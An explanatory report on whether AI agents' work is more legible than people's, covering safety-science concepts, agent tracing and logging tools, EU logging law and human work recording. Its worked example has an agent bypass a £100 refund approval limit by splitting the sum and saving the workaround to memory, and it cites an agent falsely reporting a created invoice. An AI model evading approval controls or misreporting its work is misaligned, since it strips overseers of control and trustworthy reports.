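# Is work done by AI agents more legible than work done by people?

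## What is being compared when human and AI work are called legible?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use software tools as well as produce text. Companies give agents computer work that people otherwise do, such as writing programs, answering customers and checking accounts. Because an agent acts through software, other software can record its steps as it takes them, and some people conclude that its work is easier to examine than a person's. This is a claim about legibility, which is how far someone who did not do the work can find out what was done, why, in what circumstances and with what significance.

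The problem of finding out how work is really done is much older than AI. Since at least the 1950s, researchers in ergonomics (the study of people at work and how to fit the work to them), and later in safety, have argued that managers, designers and investigators know most work only through accounts of it. These researchers developed their vocabulary by studying people, and anyone who claims that agents are more legible than people needs that vocabulary, at least to describe the human side of the comparison.

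### Work as imagined and work as done

Erik Hollnagel's *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017), an article in the aviation safety magazine *HindSight*, distinguishes work-as-imagined from work-as-done. Work-as-imagined is the set of assumptions, explicit or tacit, that people hold about how they or others should work. Work-as-done is how people actually carry out the work, on one occasion or routinely. Designers and planners have to imagine work because it hasn't happened yet, and accident investigators have to imagine it because they can't go back and watch it.

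Hollnagel traces the distinction to French ergonomics and to the 1955 book *L'analyse du travail*, by the neuropsychologist Ombredane and the statistician Faverge. Daniellou (2005) recounts in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity* that the two had studied the aptitude tests psychologists used to select adults for training, and found that the tests did not correspond to real tasks. Ombredane's introduction to the book separates "the What and the How", meaning what the task requires and how workers actually meet that requirement. Workers have to develop their own cues for recognizing how a task's demands are changing, and the analyst has to find those cues too. French ergonomists long drew a similar contrast between "prescribed work" and "real work". Daniellou notes that they later qualified it because workers also have to deal with the prescription, which makes it part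 of their real work.

The imagined version of work reliably goes wrong because anyone who prescribes work must also assume the conditions in which it will be done, which Hollnagel calls the world-as-imagined. Makers of computer chips and drugs come near to controlling those conditions, at considerable cost, but most industries cannot. A person who plans her own day soon notices when the plan has failed and changes either the plan or the work, whereas people who write procedures for others to follow at another time and place get little of this feedback. A manager who opens an agent's log the next morning is also outside the work, and hopes that the log will make up for it.

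Hollnagel wants managers to understand what determines how people work, and to manage that so that variation stays within acceptable limits. He does not want them to close the gap between the plan and the work by forcing the work to comply, and he does not think they can redraw the plan until it matches the work, because conditions, demands and resources seldom stay the same. A record that described one day's work perfectly but left out what shaped it would therefore be of limited use the next day.

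### Stand-ins for the work

Steven Shorrock, a psychologist and ergonomist who works in safety-critical industries, has taken the distinction further. In the blog series *Proxies for work-as-done* (2020), he argues that people trying to understand or change work are almost always considering a proxy for the activity, not the activity itself. In a talk to aviation safety specialists, *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes* (2024), he listed nine proxies: work as imagined, prescribed, instructed, disclosed, observed, simulated, measured, analysed and judged.

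Five of them, besides work-as-imagined, matter most for a comparison with AI. Work-as-prescribed is the official version, which organisations write into procedures and standards. Work-as-disclosed is what those who do the work say about it. *Types of Work, an Explainer*, a practitioner's blog post, defines work-as-measured as the aspects that someone can count and track. Work-as-observed is what an onlooker sees. Work-as-analysed is a specialist's breakdown of a task. That term also appears in Human Reliability's *Human factors safety critical task analysis (SCTA)*, a consultancy's guide to studying the most critical tasks at hazardous industrial sites, where the analysts like to start from a good set of written procedures. The guide uses the general form "work-as-X", so the list is evidently open to additions.

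Stand-ins can fail in different ways, and HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a set of short reports by hospital staff, has good examples. In one, the urological surgeon Craig McIlhenny describes the safety policy for operating-theatre lasers. A supervisor from a distant site usually writes the policy without knowing local practice, and staff work around it where it is impractical. When the supervisor visits, they assure him that everyone follows the rules to the letter, so their account matches the work as he imagines it and hides how they actually do it.

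Even candid people cannot always describe their work accurately. Ken Spearpoint, an emeritus consultant nurse, reports in the same collection that medical staff, usually anaesthetists, almost always force too much air into patients' lungs during resuscitation. When asked, they show that they know this is harmful, but they don't realise they are doing it. Interviews could not have revealed the problem, which was found by analysing observational data. Records can also mislead, however. According to the anaesthetist Alastair Williamson, staff appear to use the surgical safety checklist for every patient, and managers assume that they do, but in some teams it declines into ticking a box. In those teams, a completed checklist is poor evidence that anyone did the checks.

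None of Shorrock's nine terms quite describes the record that software makes automatically during work. Work-as-measured comes closest, but a measurement reflects somebody's choice of what to count, while a log can hold entire inputs and outputs. This report therefore adds a tenth term, work-as-logged, for the picture of work that automatically captured records give. Calling a log a stand-in does not prejudge how good it is, since some stand-ins come much closer to the work than others.

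### Safety-I, Safety-II and everyday work

Most people think of safety as the absence of accidents. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), calls this view Safety-I: a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Under its "find and fix" method, investigators look for the human or technical component that failed, and managers then remove the cause or put a barrier in its way. This method is based on the assumptions that a system either works or is broken, and that things go well when people work the way others imagine they do.

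Safety-II is the view that safety depends on understanding why things usually go right, as well as why they sometimes go wrong. Hollnagel and colleagues illustrate the imbalance with a failure rate of one in 10,000. Regulators, databases and conferences are devoted to the one failure, while hardly anyone studies the 9,999 successes. In hospitals the failure rate is far higher, up to 10 per cent of patients on some counts, but successes still greatly outnumber failures. Hollnagel and colleagues want to combine accident investigation with the study of ordinary success, because they argue that nobody can explain an occasional failure without knowing how the same work usually succeeds.

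Those 9,999 cases are called normal work, meaning everyday work that people rarely investigate because it ends acceptably. In HindSight, the anaesthetist Alistair Hellewell describes emergency surgery for a rupture of the main artery in the abdomen. Teams commonly shorten the standard steps, which suit planned operations, because the patient is bleeding to death. An inquiry may reprimand them for the deviation if the patient does badly, but often nobody even notes it if the patient does well. Automatic logging is attractive here because software can record a successful run in the same way as a failed one.

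Hellewell's teams made an adjustment, which means they changed the expected way of working to fit the conditions at hand. Adjustments are central to Safety-II because, according to the white paper, they lead to both good and bad outcomes, and an organisation that eliminates them will lose the good outcomes too. They are also hard to study. According to the summary of Shorrock's *The archetypes of human work* (2017), insiders come to accept adjustments and stop finding them remarkable. People therefore seldom report them. The conditions behind an adjustment may also be short-lived. Hollnagel and colleagues give the examples of a nurse with a headache and two departments in dispute over resources, and say that investigators reconstruct such causes rather than find them. According to the white paper, it is people who make adjustments, and technology can run by itself only while its environment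 is fully specified and holds no surprises. AI agents don't fit this division well, because they are software that can try another route when a step fails.

### How an agent does a piece of work

The model in an AI agent only turns an input into an output. The software around it, called the harness, assembles that input, executes the model's tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a structured request from the model, for example to run a program, query a database or send a message.

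Suppose a customer writes to a shop to say it charged her £120 twice. The harness gives the model the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a tool call to search the payments database for this customer. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the input, and runs the model again. The model then outputs a call to the refund tool, which returns an error because refunds above £100 need a manager's approval. The harness adds the error to the input, and the model outputs two calls for refunds of £60 each. Both succeed, and the run ends with a polite message to the customer.

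A model's context window is all the text and other input it receives at one step. Usually, nothing that happens during a run carries over to the next step unless the harness puts it in the window. A fact can influence the next step only if it is in the window or the model learned it in training. The shop's instructions are also in the window, so the French point that a prescription is part of the real work is literally true of agents.

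A trace is the ordered record of one agent run, made up of timed steps called spans. In the example, each model run and each tool call might have its own span.

### Four questions about a piece of work

Legibility covers several things, and a record may supply one and lack another. Hospital rules, for example, say that whoever requests an X-ray must complete and sign the form. But an anonymous contributor to HindSight reports that in the operating theatre the anaesthetist often signs, because the surgeon has usually scrubbed and must stay sterile. Radiology managers refused to believe that their own staff were allowing this.

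| Question | The X-ray form | The refund |
|---|---|---|
| What was done? | The anaesthetist filled in and signed the surgeon's request. | The agent made two refunds of £60 after an attempt at one of £120 failed. |
| Why? | The surgeon was sterile. | The limit blocked the single refund. Why the model then split the sum, and did not ask a manager, is a further question. |
| In what circumstances? | Surgery was under way, under a rule that made no allowance for it. | The shop had set a limit of £100, for reasons that may or may not appear in the agent's instructions. |
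| What did it mean? | A practical routine to the theatre staff, and a breach of the rules to the managers. | Useful persistence, or evasion of a financial control. |

The question about circumstances has no natural boundary. In his talk, Shorrock names twelve kinds of influence on work-as-done, including personal, economic, legal, temporal and organisational ones, and any of them might affect a signature or a refund. The question about meaning is different from the others because two people can agree on every fact and still answer it differently. Whether the split refund was a welcome adjustment depends on what the limit was for. If the limit was meant to catch fraud, the agent defeated its purpose. If it was an old rule that staff ignored every day, the agent did what a sensible clerk would have done, and the shop has learned that the rule is out of date.

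### The case for legibility and the case against

People who expect agents to be unusually legible can put their case as follows.

1. An agent acts only through interfaces that software controls. Every tool call goes out through the harness and every result comes back through it.
2. The harness can record all of this as it happens, without depending on anyone's memory or honesty.
3. Organisations can keep the records of every run, including the runs that ended well, and can search them.
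4. The logs of an agent's work therefore come close to work-as-done.

The same reasoning appears in organisational psychology. Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton (2023) welcome video capture and organisational metrics in *The importance of understanding work-as-done* because these let researchers observe practice directly, without shadowing people or relying on what they recall afterwards. In one of their own studies, they filmed simulated job interviews with three fixed cameras. The optimist would add that an agent's workplace has the equivalent of a camera built in, and that it can run all the time.

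The sceptic grants the completeness of the record and disputes what follows from it.

1. Let the trace contain every action of the agent, with every input and output, in the right order. It then answers the question of what was done.
2. Inputs and actions do not by themselves explain the computation that led from one to the other, so the trace may leave open why the agent acted as it did.
3. The harness records what reached it. Circumstances that shaped the task without entering the harness leave no mark in the trace.
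4. What an action meant depends on purposes and standards, and on what people would ordinarily have done, and a list of actions need not include any of these.
5. Complete capture of actions therefore does not amount to legibility, and work-as-logged remains one more stand-in for work-as-done.

Part of this disagreement is about what work-as-done includes, which the safety literature defines in different ways. Hollnagel writes that the term refers to "(descriptions of)" how people do something, and by that wording a sufficiently good log might qualify. Shorrock, on his blog, counts cognitive work as work-as-done, along with what people say and what they do with their hands. If the same applies to agents, the model's computation is part of the work, and a log without it omits some of the work, not only an explanation of it. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams describe work-as-done as the direct experience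 of those who do the work, a definition that is hard to apply to an agent.

The sceptic's objections also apply to human work. A video of an operation does not record the surgeon's reasons, a staff shortage elsewhere in the hospital, or whether a colleague would have called the incision bold or careless. Even if an agent's log had every gap on the sceptic's list, an outsider could still learn more from it than anyone can learn about a person doing the same job.

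## What can be recorded when an AI agent works?

What a trace contains depends on where in the agent's software the recording takes place and how much of the record the agent's owner keeps. The optimist and the sceptic both assumed that a trace contains every action the agent takes, with every input and output, but a real trace may contain less.

### One step, from input to memory

An agent's run repeats a short cycle, and software can record each step. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes an unusually thorough recorder called TRACE, which researchers can use to test how an agent's instructions, tools and memories affect its behaviour. TRACE runs on Pi, an open-source harness.

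The harness first assembles the context, which consists of the standing instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls and any memories from previous runs. TRACE saves this context in full before every model call, so a researcher can read what the harness gave the model instead of guessing it from the answer.

The harness then puts the context into a request in the format the model's provider expects and sends it. TRACE also saves this request, which would reveal any difference between what the harness assembled and what it sent. It records both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reports, because a provider can change which model a name refers to.

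The model usually runs on the provider's computers and returns text, tool calls or both. The harness can save everything that comes back, but it has no access to the computation that produced it. Some models also write reasoning text before they answer or act, and the provider may return that text in full, return a summary or withhold it.

If the model calls a tool, the result is added to the context, so it also appears in the record of the next model call. TRACE logs each tool call, each tool's description, and any changes to files in the agent's workspace. The cycle may end with a change to the agent's memory. TRACE records which memories the harness selects, how it words them for the model, where it inserts them, and whether anything alters them later.

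Hagar's own experiment is a good argument for logging the full context. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, and every model received the same ten search results for a given question. In most trials the harness also inserted a short memory, in a message that a user would not see. When the memory named a publisher the user liked to read, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. A log of only the question, the search results and the answer would not explain this change, but the full context includes the memory. Nobody could make a comparable record of everything a clerk had read and heard before she opened a customer's letter. The agent's record is still incomplete, because it omits what the model learned in training, which also influences its output.

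TRACE is a laboratory tool, and Hagar does not try to reproduce commercial products, which seldom give outsiders this much access. But the companies that run agents for users tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs, Chan notes in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a summary of a 2024 paper. People who run agents on their own hardware would have to set up the logging themselves, and some may not bother.

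Other tools record less. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a logging package that attaches to an existing agent without changes to the agent's code. Its operational records show which function ran, for how long and with what outcome. Its cognitive records hold prompts, outputs and any reasoning text the package can extract, and its contextual records cover exchanges with outside systems such as databases and websites. Shared identifiers connect the three, so a reader can tell which database query belonged to which part of the run. However, the package stores only a summary of each function's arguments and results. For a refund, that might mean the number of arguments and the type of the result, but not the amount. AlSayyad and colleagues say the package adds little running time, but they report no measurements.

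### A refund, line by line

The following trace is a constructed example. It continues the case of the shop that charged a customer £120 twice and adds a memory note at the end. The harness in the example records as much as TRACE does.

| Line | What the trace contains | What the line establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model run | Input: the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the tool descriptions. Output: a call to search the payments database. | What the harness gave the model at the start, and that the first action was to check the payments. |
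| 2. Tool | Payment search. Result: two charges of £120, 41 seconds apart. | The data that the model's next step could draw on. |
| 3. Model run | Output: a call to refund £120. | The first attempt was for the full sum. |
| 4. Tool | Refund of £120. Result: an error, because refunds above £100 need a manager's approval. | The limit blocked the refund, and the error message named the way to proceed. |
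| 5. Model run | Output: two calls to refund £60 each. | The model split the sum after the harness had returned the error. |
| 6. Tool | Refund of £60. Result: success, with a reference number. | The refund tool accepted the first half. |
| 7. Tool | Refund of £60. Result: success, with a reference number. | The tool accepted the second half, and the total matches the duplicate charge. |
| 8. Model run | Output: a message telling the customer that her £120 is on its way. | What the agent told the customer. |
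| 9. Memory | New note: "Refunds above £100 fail. Two smaller ones work." | Later runs may receive this advice. |

The order of lines 4 and 5 matters, and a person who had handled forty refunds that day might not remember it correctly. The shop's instructions in line 1 can also show whether the model had the £100 limit in its context window before it output the call for £120. If it did not, the error message in line 4 was the first mention of the limit during the run.

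Each tool line shows only what the tool returned. The payments database could be wrong about the duplicate charge, and a refund the tool accepted could still fail to reach the customer's account. The nine lines also do not show why the model split the sum, and any reasoning text the provider returned might not accurately explain it.

Line 9 may be the most valuable to anyone who studies normal work. The run ended well, but the note could turn a one-time workaround for the limit into the shop's routine. People seldom write down a routine like this on the day it begins.

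### The agent's report and the record

Line 8 is the agent's own account of its work, so it is work-as-disclosed, although it appears within work-as-logged. The two can disagree. Galarza (2026), in *Your agent reported success. It failed*, describes a business operations agent that announced in a workplace chat that it had created an invoice when none existed. The logs and the monitoring dashboard showed no problem, and only a trace explained what had gone wrong. Galarza uses "logs" to mean a list of events in order, and "trace" to mean a record that also connects events to their causes.

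This account comes from one engineer's newsletter, which gives no technical detail and doesn't describe what the trace contained or how often such things happen. The model writes the message, but the harness records the tool calls, so if an agent reports a refund and the trace contains no successful call to the refund tool, a person or a simple program can find the mismatch. When staff assured the hospital supervisor that everyone followed the laser rules, the supervisor had no second record to compare with their word.

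Someone still has to compare the agent's message with the trace. Galarza's dashboard tracked the health of the system and showed no failure. He recommends measuring the quality of the agent's work separately. Comparing the message with the trace would miss cases where the tool wrongly returned a success, because the two would then agree.

### What happens below the harness

The optimist's premise that an agent acts only through interfaces that software controls is true of the tool call, but the tool is also a program, and it may start other programs, change files or contact other computers before it returns a result. For example, when a coding agent calls a tool to run tests, the tool might start a command interpreter, which starts a second program that reads source files, writes a report and opens a network connection. The agent's trace may contain only the call and its result.

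The computer's operating system can record these effects, but Wong and Chen (2026) explain in *ExecWeave* that its records don't show which agent or tool call was responsible. The operating system identifies each running program, or process, by a number, and several agents and unrelated programs may be running at once. The agent's trace contains only what the agent's software reported, so the presence of a command in the trace does not prove that it ran.

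Their system, ExecWeave, collects both records, keeps them separate and tries to link them. For each command in the agent's trace, it looks for processes that started soon afterwards (by default, within three seconds) and whose program name or arguments fit the command. It adds a link only if exactly one process fits, and labels the link as an inference, not as proof of cause. Wong and Chen accept missing links because a wrong link can attribute one agent's action to another.

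The collector is designed to work on Windows, macOS and Linux, but it was tested only on Linux. It takes snapshots of the running processes at intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between two snapshots. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, it detected a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials. With a snapshot every 500 milliseconds, it never detected a process that short. At that interval, it detected a process lasting about a quarter of a second in 13 of 30 trials and one lasting about half a second in all 30.

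Missed processes can also lead to false links. When Wong and Chen removed the true process from a test record and left one similar process in place, ExecWeave could link the command to the similar one. A much simpler matching rule did equally well on their constructed cases, so the tests support the policy of abstaining when in doubt but provide little evidence of how accurate the links are in practice.

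Collecting the data also slowed the computer considerably. On three test workloads, the median increase in running time was 408.8 per cent for the shortest, 85.2 per cent for the middle one and 62.3 per cent for the longest. The shortest took 0.09 seconds without the collector and 0.47 seconds with it, so much of its increase was probably fixed start-up time. All three consisted largely of file operations and short-lived processes. An agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model might slow down proportionally less, but Wong and Chen did not measure that. Their one test with a real agent framework was a single run with four model calls. ExecWeave captured both records and drew three links between agents and the process they ran in, which shows that the two layers can be joined but not how reliably.

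For Linux, ExecWeave also offers a more thorough method that follows a program's requests to the operating system and can attribute file and network activity to particular processes. But no method on the shop's machine can record what happens inside other companies' machines. If the refund tool contacts a payment company, the shop's computer can record the connection and the reply, but only the payment company can record what happened in between. The same gaps exist when a clerk presses a refund button, so they weaken the claim that an agent's log is complete without making the clerk's work any easier to examine.

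### What logging systems keep

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026. They found that logging systems commonly keep inputs, outputs, timings and other operational details, because software can observe these directly. Fewer systems keep reasoning text or information about permissions, which another part of the software has to supply. Systems also record a single agent's activity more consistently than exchanges between agents, where the log has to preserve which agent passed what to which.

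The missing permissions would matter in the refund case. The trace shows that the tool refused £120 and accepted £60 twice, but not whether the shop had authorised the agent to refund up to £100 per payment, per customer or per day. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the agent exceeded its authority. Wang and colleagues stress that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence missing from the log. Software can reconstruct a plausible line of reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, but only by inference.

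The survey covers published research but not industrial documentation, so it is an imperfect guide to what companies do. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is a better clue because several commercial tracing products build on it. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define types of span for operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool. For a call to a model, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require the type of operation and the provider's name, and recommend details such as the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Messages to and from the model, system instructions and tool descriptions are "Opt-In", which means that the software records them only if someone switches this on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* treat messages in the same way.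 In April 2026 the conventions for model calls still had the status "Development", so these rules may change.

If the shop's trace followed these defaults, lines 1, 3, 5 and 8 would give the model's name, the time and perhaps the number of tokens. They would omit the customer's complaint, the shop's instructions and everything the model wrote. A reader could see how long the agent worked and that it met an error, which is roughly what a manager learns about a clerk from a time sheet and a fault report.

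The standard leaves content out for good reasons. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data, so its conventions let software filter or shorten messages even when a company has chosen to record them. Chan suggests that it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the exact inputs and outputs. Recording only the tool's name would protect the customer, but it would also hide the amounts and any sign that the agent had split the refund.

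Companies can also save storage by keeping only a sample of their traces. OpenTelemetry lists details that software should supply at the start of a span, such as the type of operation and the model requested, because they may help to decide whether to keep it. None of these details indicates how the run will end, so a sample chosen this way need not favour failures. A company could instead wait for the outcome, keep every run with an error and discard most of the rest, but its archive would then have the bias towards failures that Hollnagel and colleagues criticise. Time limits on storage can also leave records missing when a question arises late, and Chan notes that people may recognise harmful behaviour only long after it occurred.

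A complete trace is also of little use to people who cannot open it. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's blog post, describes how one company improved its logging in three stages. At first the agents printed their logs to a cloud account, where even many engineers did not know to look. Next, every run posted its settings, its tools and a link to the logs in a chat channel. Finally, the company adopted a commercial tracing tool that displays each span. This made faults much easier to find, but the company mostly reserves accounts for its technology staff. *Building an internal agent* calls this a minor problem, since few others would investigate a fault. The problem would be larger for a company that wanted to learn from everyday work, because the people who understand refunds, for example, may work in customer service.

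### The legal duty to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it once it is on the market, and oversee its operation. Under other articles of the Act, companies that provide or use such a system must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

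These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use and the input data that led to a match. For other high-risk systems, the article states the purpose of the logs but does not mention prompts, tool results or reasoning text, so a company could arguably comply with a much less detailed record than the nine lines above. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, in which case Article 12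 would not require the shop to log its work.

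## How much of human work can be recorded?

Human work can leave detailed records too. An agent with a full trace should be compared with human work studied by the best methods available. Comparing it with a clerk whom nobody observed mainly shows how much effort went into the recording. Aviation and medicine are good test cases because researchers there have used both automatic recording and trained observers on the same kind of work and can see what each misses.

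### Flight recorders and observers in the cockpit

Airliners automatically record measurements such as speed and altitude. In flight-data monitoring, an airline downloads these measurements and searches them for exceedances, or values outside a set limit, such as too high a descent rate close to the runway. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), trained observers, most of them active pilots at the airline, sit in the cockpit's spare seat on ordinary scheduled flights. They note the difficulties the crew met, the errors it made and how it dealt with them, and write a description of the whole flight.

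*Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), guidance from the US aviation regulator (the FAA), describes flight-data monitoring as having the "airplane perspective". The monitoring runs every day and can reveal a deviation that the crew did not notice or chose not to report. Audit observers see only a sample of flights. The FAA recommends observing at least 50 flights in each of an airline's fleets about every three years, so observers could easily miss something rare.

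However, the measurements contain little about the crew. In *Drawing the Line*, Darby (2012) reports that specialists at IranAir believe recorder data cannot show how a crew behaved or in what circumstances. Suppose a captain mishears an instruction from air traffic control, and the first officer corrects him before he touches the controls. The measurements would look like those of any other flight, but an observer would hear both the mistake and the correction.

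Such events are common. In IranAir's first audit, in 2009, crews made at least one error on 94 per cent of the observed flights, and as many as 20 on a single flight. On 73 per cent of flights they faced at least one "threat", meaning an outside condition they had to manage, such as a thunderstorm or badly loaded cargo. IranAir observed as few as ten flights in some fleets, so these figures are rough. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), who helped develop the audit, argue that what matters about everyday threats and errors is how crews manage them. An audit is therefore a study of normal work, though it describes much of that work in terms of error.

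Observers also see the time-saving shortcuts that experienced pilots develop but seldom use during a line check, when an examiner is assessing them. An audit can collect the good shortcuts for other pilots and identify the ones that rest on a false assumption about safety. It can also show that a procedure is at fault. In the FAA's example, if 5 per cent of crews get a spoken check wrong, there may be a problem with those crews, but if 50 per cent do, the check itself is probably at fault.

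Airlines can use audits to decide what to look for in flight data, and flight data to decide what to look for in audits. If an audit finds many unstable approaches, the airline can set new limits for approaches and, until the next audit, use flight data to check whether crews keep to them. The recorder also runs on flights that stay within all limits, so the airline is choosing to focus its analysis on exceedances. A company that kept every agent trace but opened only those with errors would be making the same choice.

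### Health-record logs checked against observation

Doctors and nurses do much of their paperwork in an electronic health record, the software that holds patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. This software keeps an audit log, an automatic list of who opened or changed what, and when. Hospitals keep these logs mainly to catch people who look at records without permission, but researchers also use them to study clinical work. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 such studies and found only eight that reported checking their measures against another source.

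Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observed and timed 101 visits to nine primary care doctors at three clinics and compared their timings with the computer log. For events that involved the computer, such as a doctor logging in, the average difference was a minute or less, but individual visits varied more. The researchers adjusted their method of reading the log to fit these visits, so it might be less accurate on new ones.

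Yan and colleagues call steps that left no entry in the log "black holes". For example, the log did not record when the doctor entered the room. The time between entering and logging in averaged 2.6 minutes according to their results table, but 4.6 according to their text. It varied greatly between doctors, some of whom presumably talked to the patient before logging in. To estimate it for other visits, the researchers drew random values from the distribution of times they had observed. That is a reasonable way to calculate averages over thousands of visits, but it can't be used to tell how a doctor greeted a particular patient.

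Audit logs can also be wrong about how long people use a computer. *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared audit logs with screen recordings for 31 clinicians in a children's intensive care unit. The sample covered 91 clinician-days, each being one person's use of the system on one day. The logs were accurate about how long people were signed in, with a median of 61 minutes a day against 63 on the recordings. But the median active time estimated from the logs was 10 minutes a day, against 47 on the recordings.

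The estimate was low because it allowed at most one minute for each action and counted the rest of any longer pause as idle. Someone who opened a long note and read it for five minutes was counted as active for only one. The recordings probably gave too high a figure, since Sinha and colleagues deducted only pauses long enough for the screen to lock, which took between 5 and 15 minutes. The true figure is probably between the two.

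Other researchers have allowed pauses of five seconds to five minutes before counting a clinician as inactive, according to Rule and colleagues. No threshold can distinguish a doctor who spent three minutes reading without touching the computer from one who had walked away. Gaps in an agent's trace are easier to interpret, because the harness can record when it called the model or a tool and when it received the response.

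A larger limitation is that much clinical work happens away from the computer. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2019 study in which an observer followed 20 emergency doctors for one shift each, 150 hours in all. The median doctor spent 34 per cent of the shift at the computer, 27 per cent with patients, 16 per cent talking to staff and almost 10 per cent on the phone. Even a perfect log of computer use would have covered only about a third of the shift.

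The observer missed things as well. To protect patients' privacy, the observer waited outside their rooms and assumed that doctors spent all their time inside on patient care. When a doctor did two things at once, the observer recorded whichever seemed to be the main one. Observation stopped when the doctor finished with patients, so Henreid and colleagues used the audit log for the hours that followed and found a median of another 1.3 hours of computer work. Some of this work may have taken place at home, where it would have been hard to observe.

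### The black box in the operating theatre

Surgery may be the most fully recorded kind of physical work. The operating-room black box, named after the flight recorder, captures video, sound, the patient's vital signs and data about the room on one timeline. Researchers can replay an operation as often as they like, whereas an observer in a cockpit sees a flight only once.

The recording still needs a good deal of interpretation. Nensi, Palter and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing the Operating Room Black Box to Characterize Intraoperative Delays*, used the system to study 25 keyhole hysterectomies at a Canadian hospital, aiming to identify the steps of each operation, the distractions, errors and threats, and how well the team worked together. A microphone can pick up a conversation about the next patient, but someone has to decide whether it distracted the surgeon or helped the team to prepare.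 Expert raters and software analyse the recordings after the operation, according to *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program*, a case study from Ottawa.

Raters do not all use the same definitions. *Enhancing Surgical Safety and Efficiency*, a 2025 review of surgical recorders, found that rates of distraction varied widely and linked this to differing definitions of distraction. Error counts also depend on the standard the raters apply, not only on what the surgeons do. For example, *The OR black box in urology* cites a median of 20 errors per operation from one system's first year of use.

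Hospitals also limit what the system records. *Implementing structured team debriefing using a Black Box in the operating room* describes a hospital in Amsterdam where recording began at the "time-out", when the team makes its final checks before surgery, and ended at the "sign-out" afterwards. The patient had consented and was fully covered by surgical drapes, and the system removed personal identifiers from the data. These limits are sensible, but they exclude any earlier discussion of whether to operate or how to manage with a missing nurse. The team could supply some of that background because the hospital used the recordings to debrief the people who had done the work.

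*The OR black box in urology* describes systematic monitoring of this kind as largely absent from routine surgery. The best records of human work are therefore far better than the usual ones, and anyone comparing people with agents should say which kind of record they mean.

### What people do when someone is watching

Recording people can change how they work. The FAA warns that pilots who regard an audit as a way to "spy on their cockpits" will give an "angel" performance instead of their usual one. It also advises airlines to wait at least a year after a serious accident before holding an audit, because pilots will be too sensitive to observation for the results to be normal.

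The effects of long-term monitoring are less obvious. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2022 meta-analysis of more than 23,000 people by the management researcher Daniel Ravid. The analysis found no correlation between the level of monitoring and how well people performed, though monitoring tended to increase stress. The psychologist Cornelius König, who reviewed the research in 2025, says workers may briefly try harder but then return to their routines.

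This partly helps anyone who wants to study normal work, because a recorder that people have stopped noticing is more likely to capture what they usually do. But people can change how they work while their performance stays the same. Ravid describes employees who tap the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch, which puts false activity into the log. In a 2020 study, electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed the legal limits on driving hours but more likely to crash. The Scientific American article doesn't explain why. A manager who saw only the record of hours would have concluded that the drivers had become safer.

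The effect of monitoring also depends on how workers understand it. In a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelance platform Upwork, the productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20 per cent after they were allowed to switch off the monitoring software without being told why. It did not fall among those told that the permission was a reward for good work. Language models can also behave differently when tested, but not because of stress or fear of dismissal.

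People have good reasons to limit what they disclose, most obviously to avoid blame. *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* describes a "culture of secrecy" in France around events during surgery and says staff underuse the tools for reporting them. Researchers who want candour therefore have to protect the people they observe. *Using a Clinical Workflow Analysis to Enhance eHealth Implementation Planning*, a guide to observing clinics, recommends agreeing with the clinic's leaders beforehand that nothing observed will affect anyone's employment.

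Aviation has taken this furthest. The FAA wants leaders of the pilots' association to take part in an audit from the beginning. Before the audit starts, every pilot should receive a letter, signed by management and the pilots' representatives, promising that the data will be confidential and that nobody will suffer for what an observer sees. Any pilot may refuse to have an observer on board. The U.S. Air Force's *LOSA Brochure* also rules out recording names or interviewing crews after the flight.

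This protection makes the work somewhat less legible. An analyst who, three months later, reads an anonymous account of an odd decision cannot ask the crew about it, and the pilots who refuse an observer may not be typical. Without the protection, though, the crew would probably have been on their best behavior in front of the observer. An agent needs no such agreement for itself, but the customers and colleagues whose words appear in its trace may well want one.

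### Office work under closer recording

Office work is the closest human equivalent of what agents do, and some employers now record it in great detail. In April 2026, Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) reported that Meta was installing a tool called the Model Capability Initiative on its US employees' computers. The tool captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and takes occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wants the data to train agents that can do office tasks by themselves. According to a memo quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), the screenshots provide context, so Meta evidently does not expect keystrokes and clicks to be enough.

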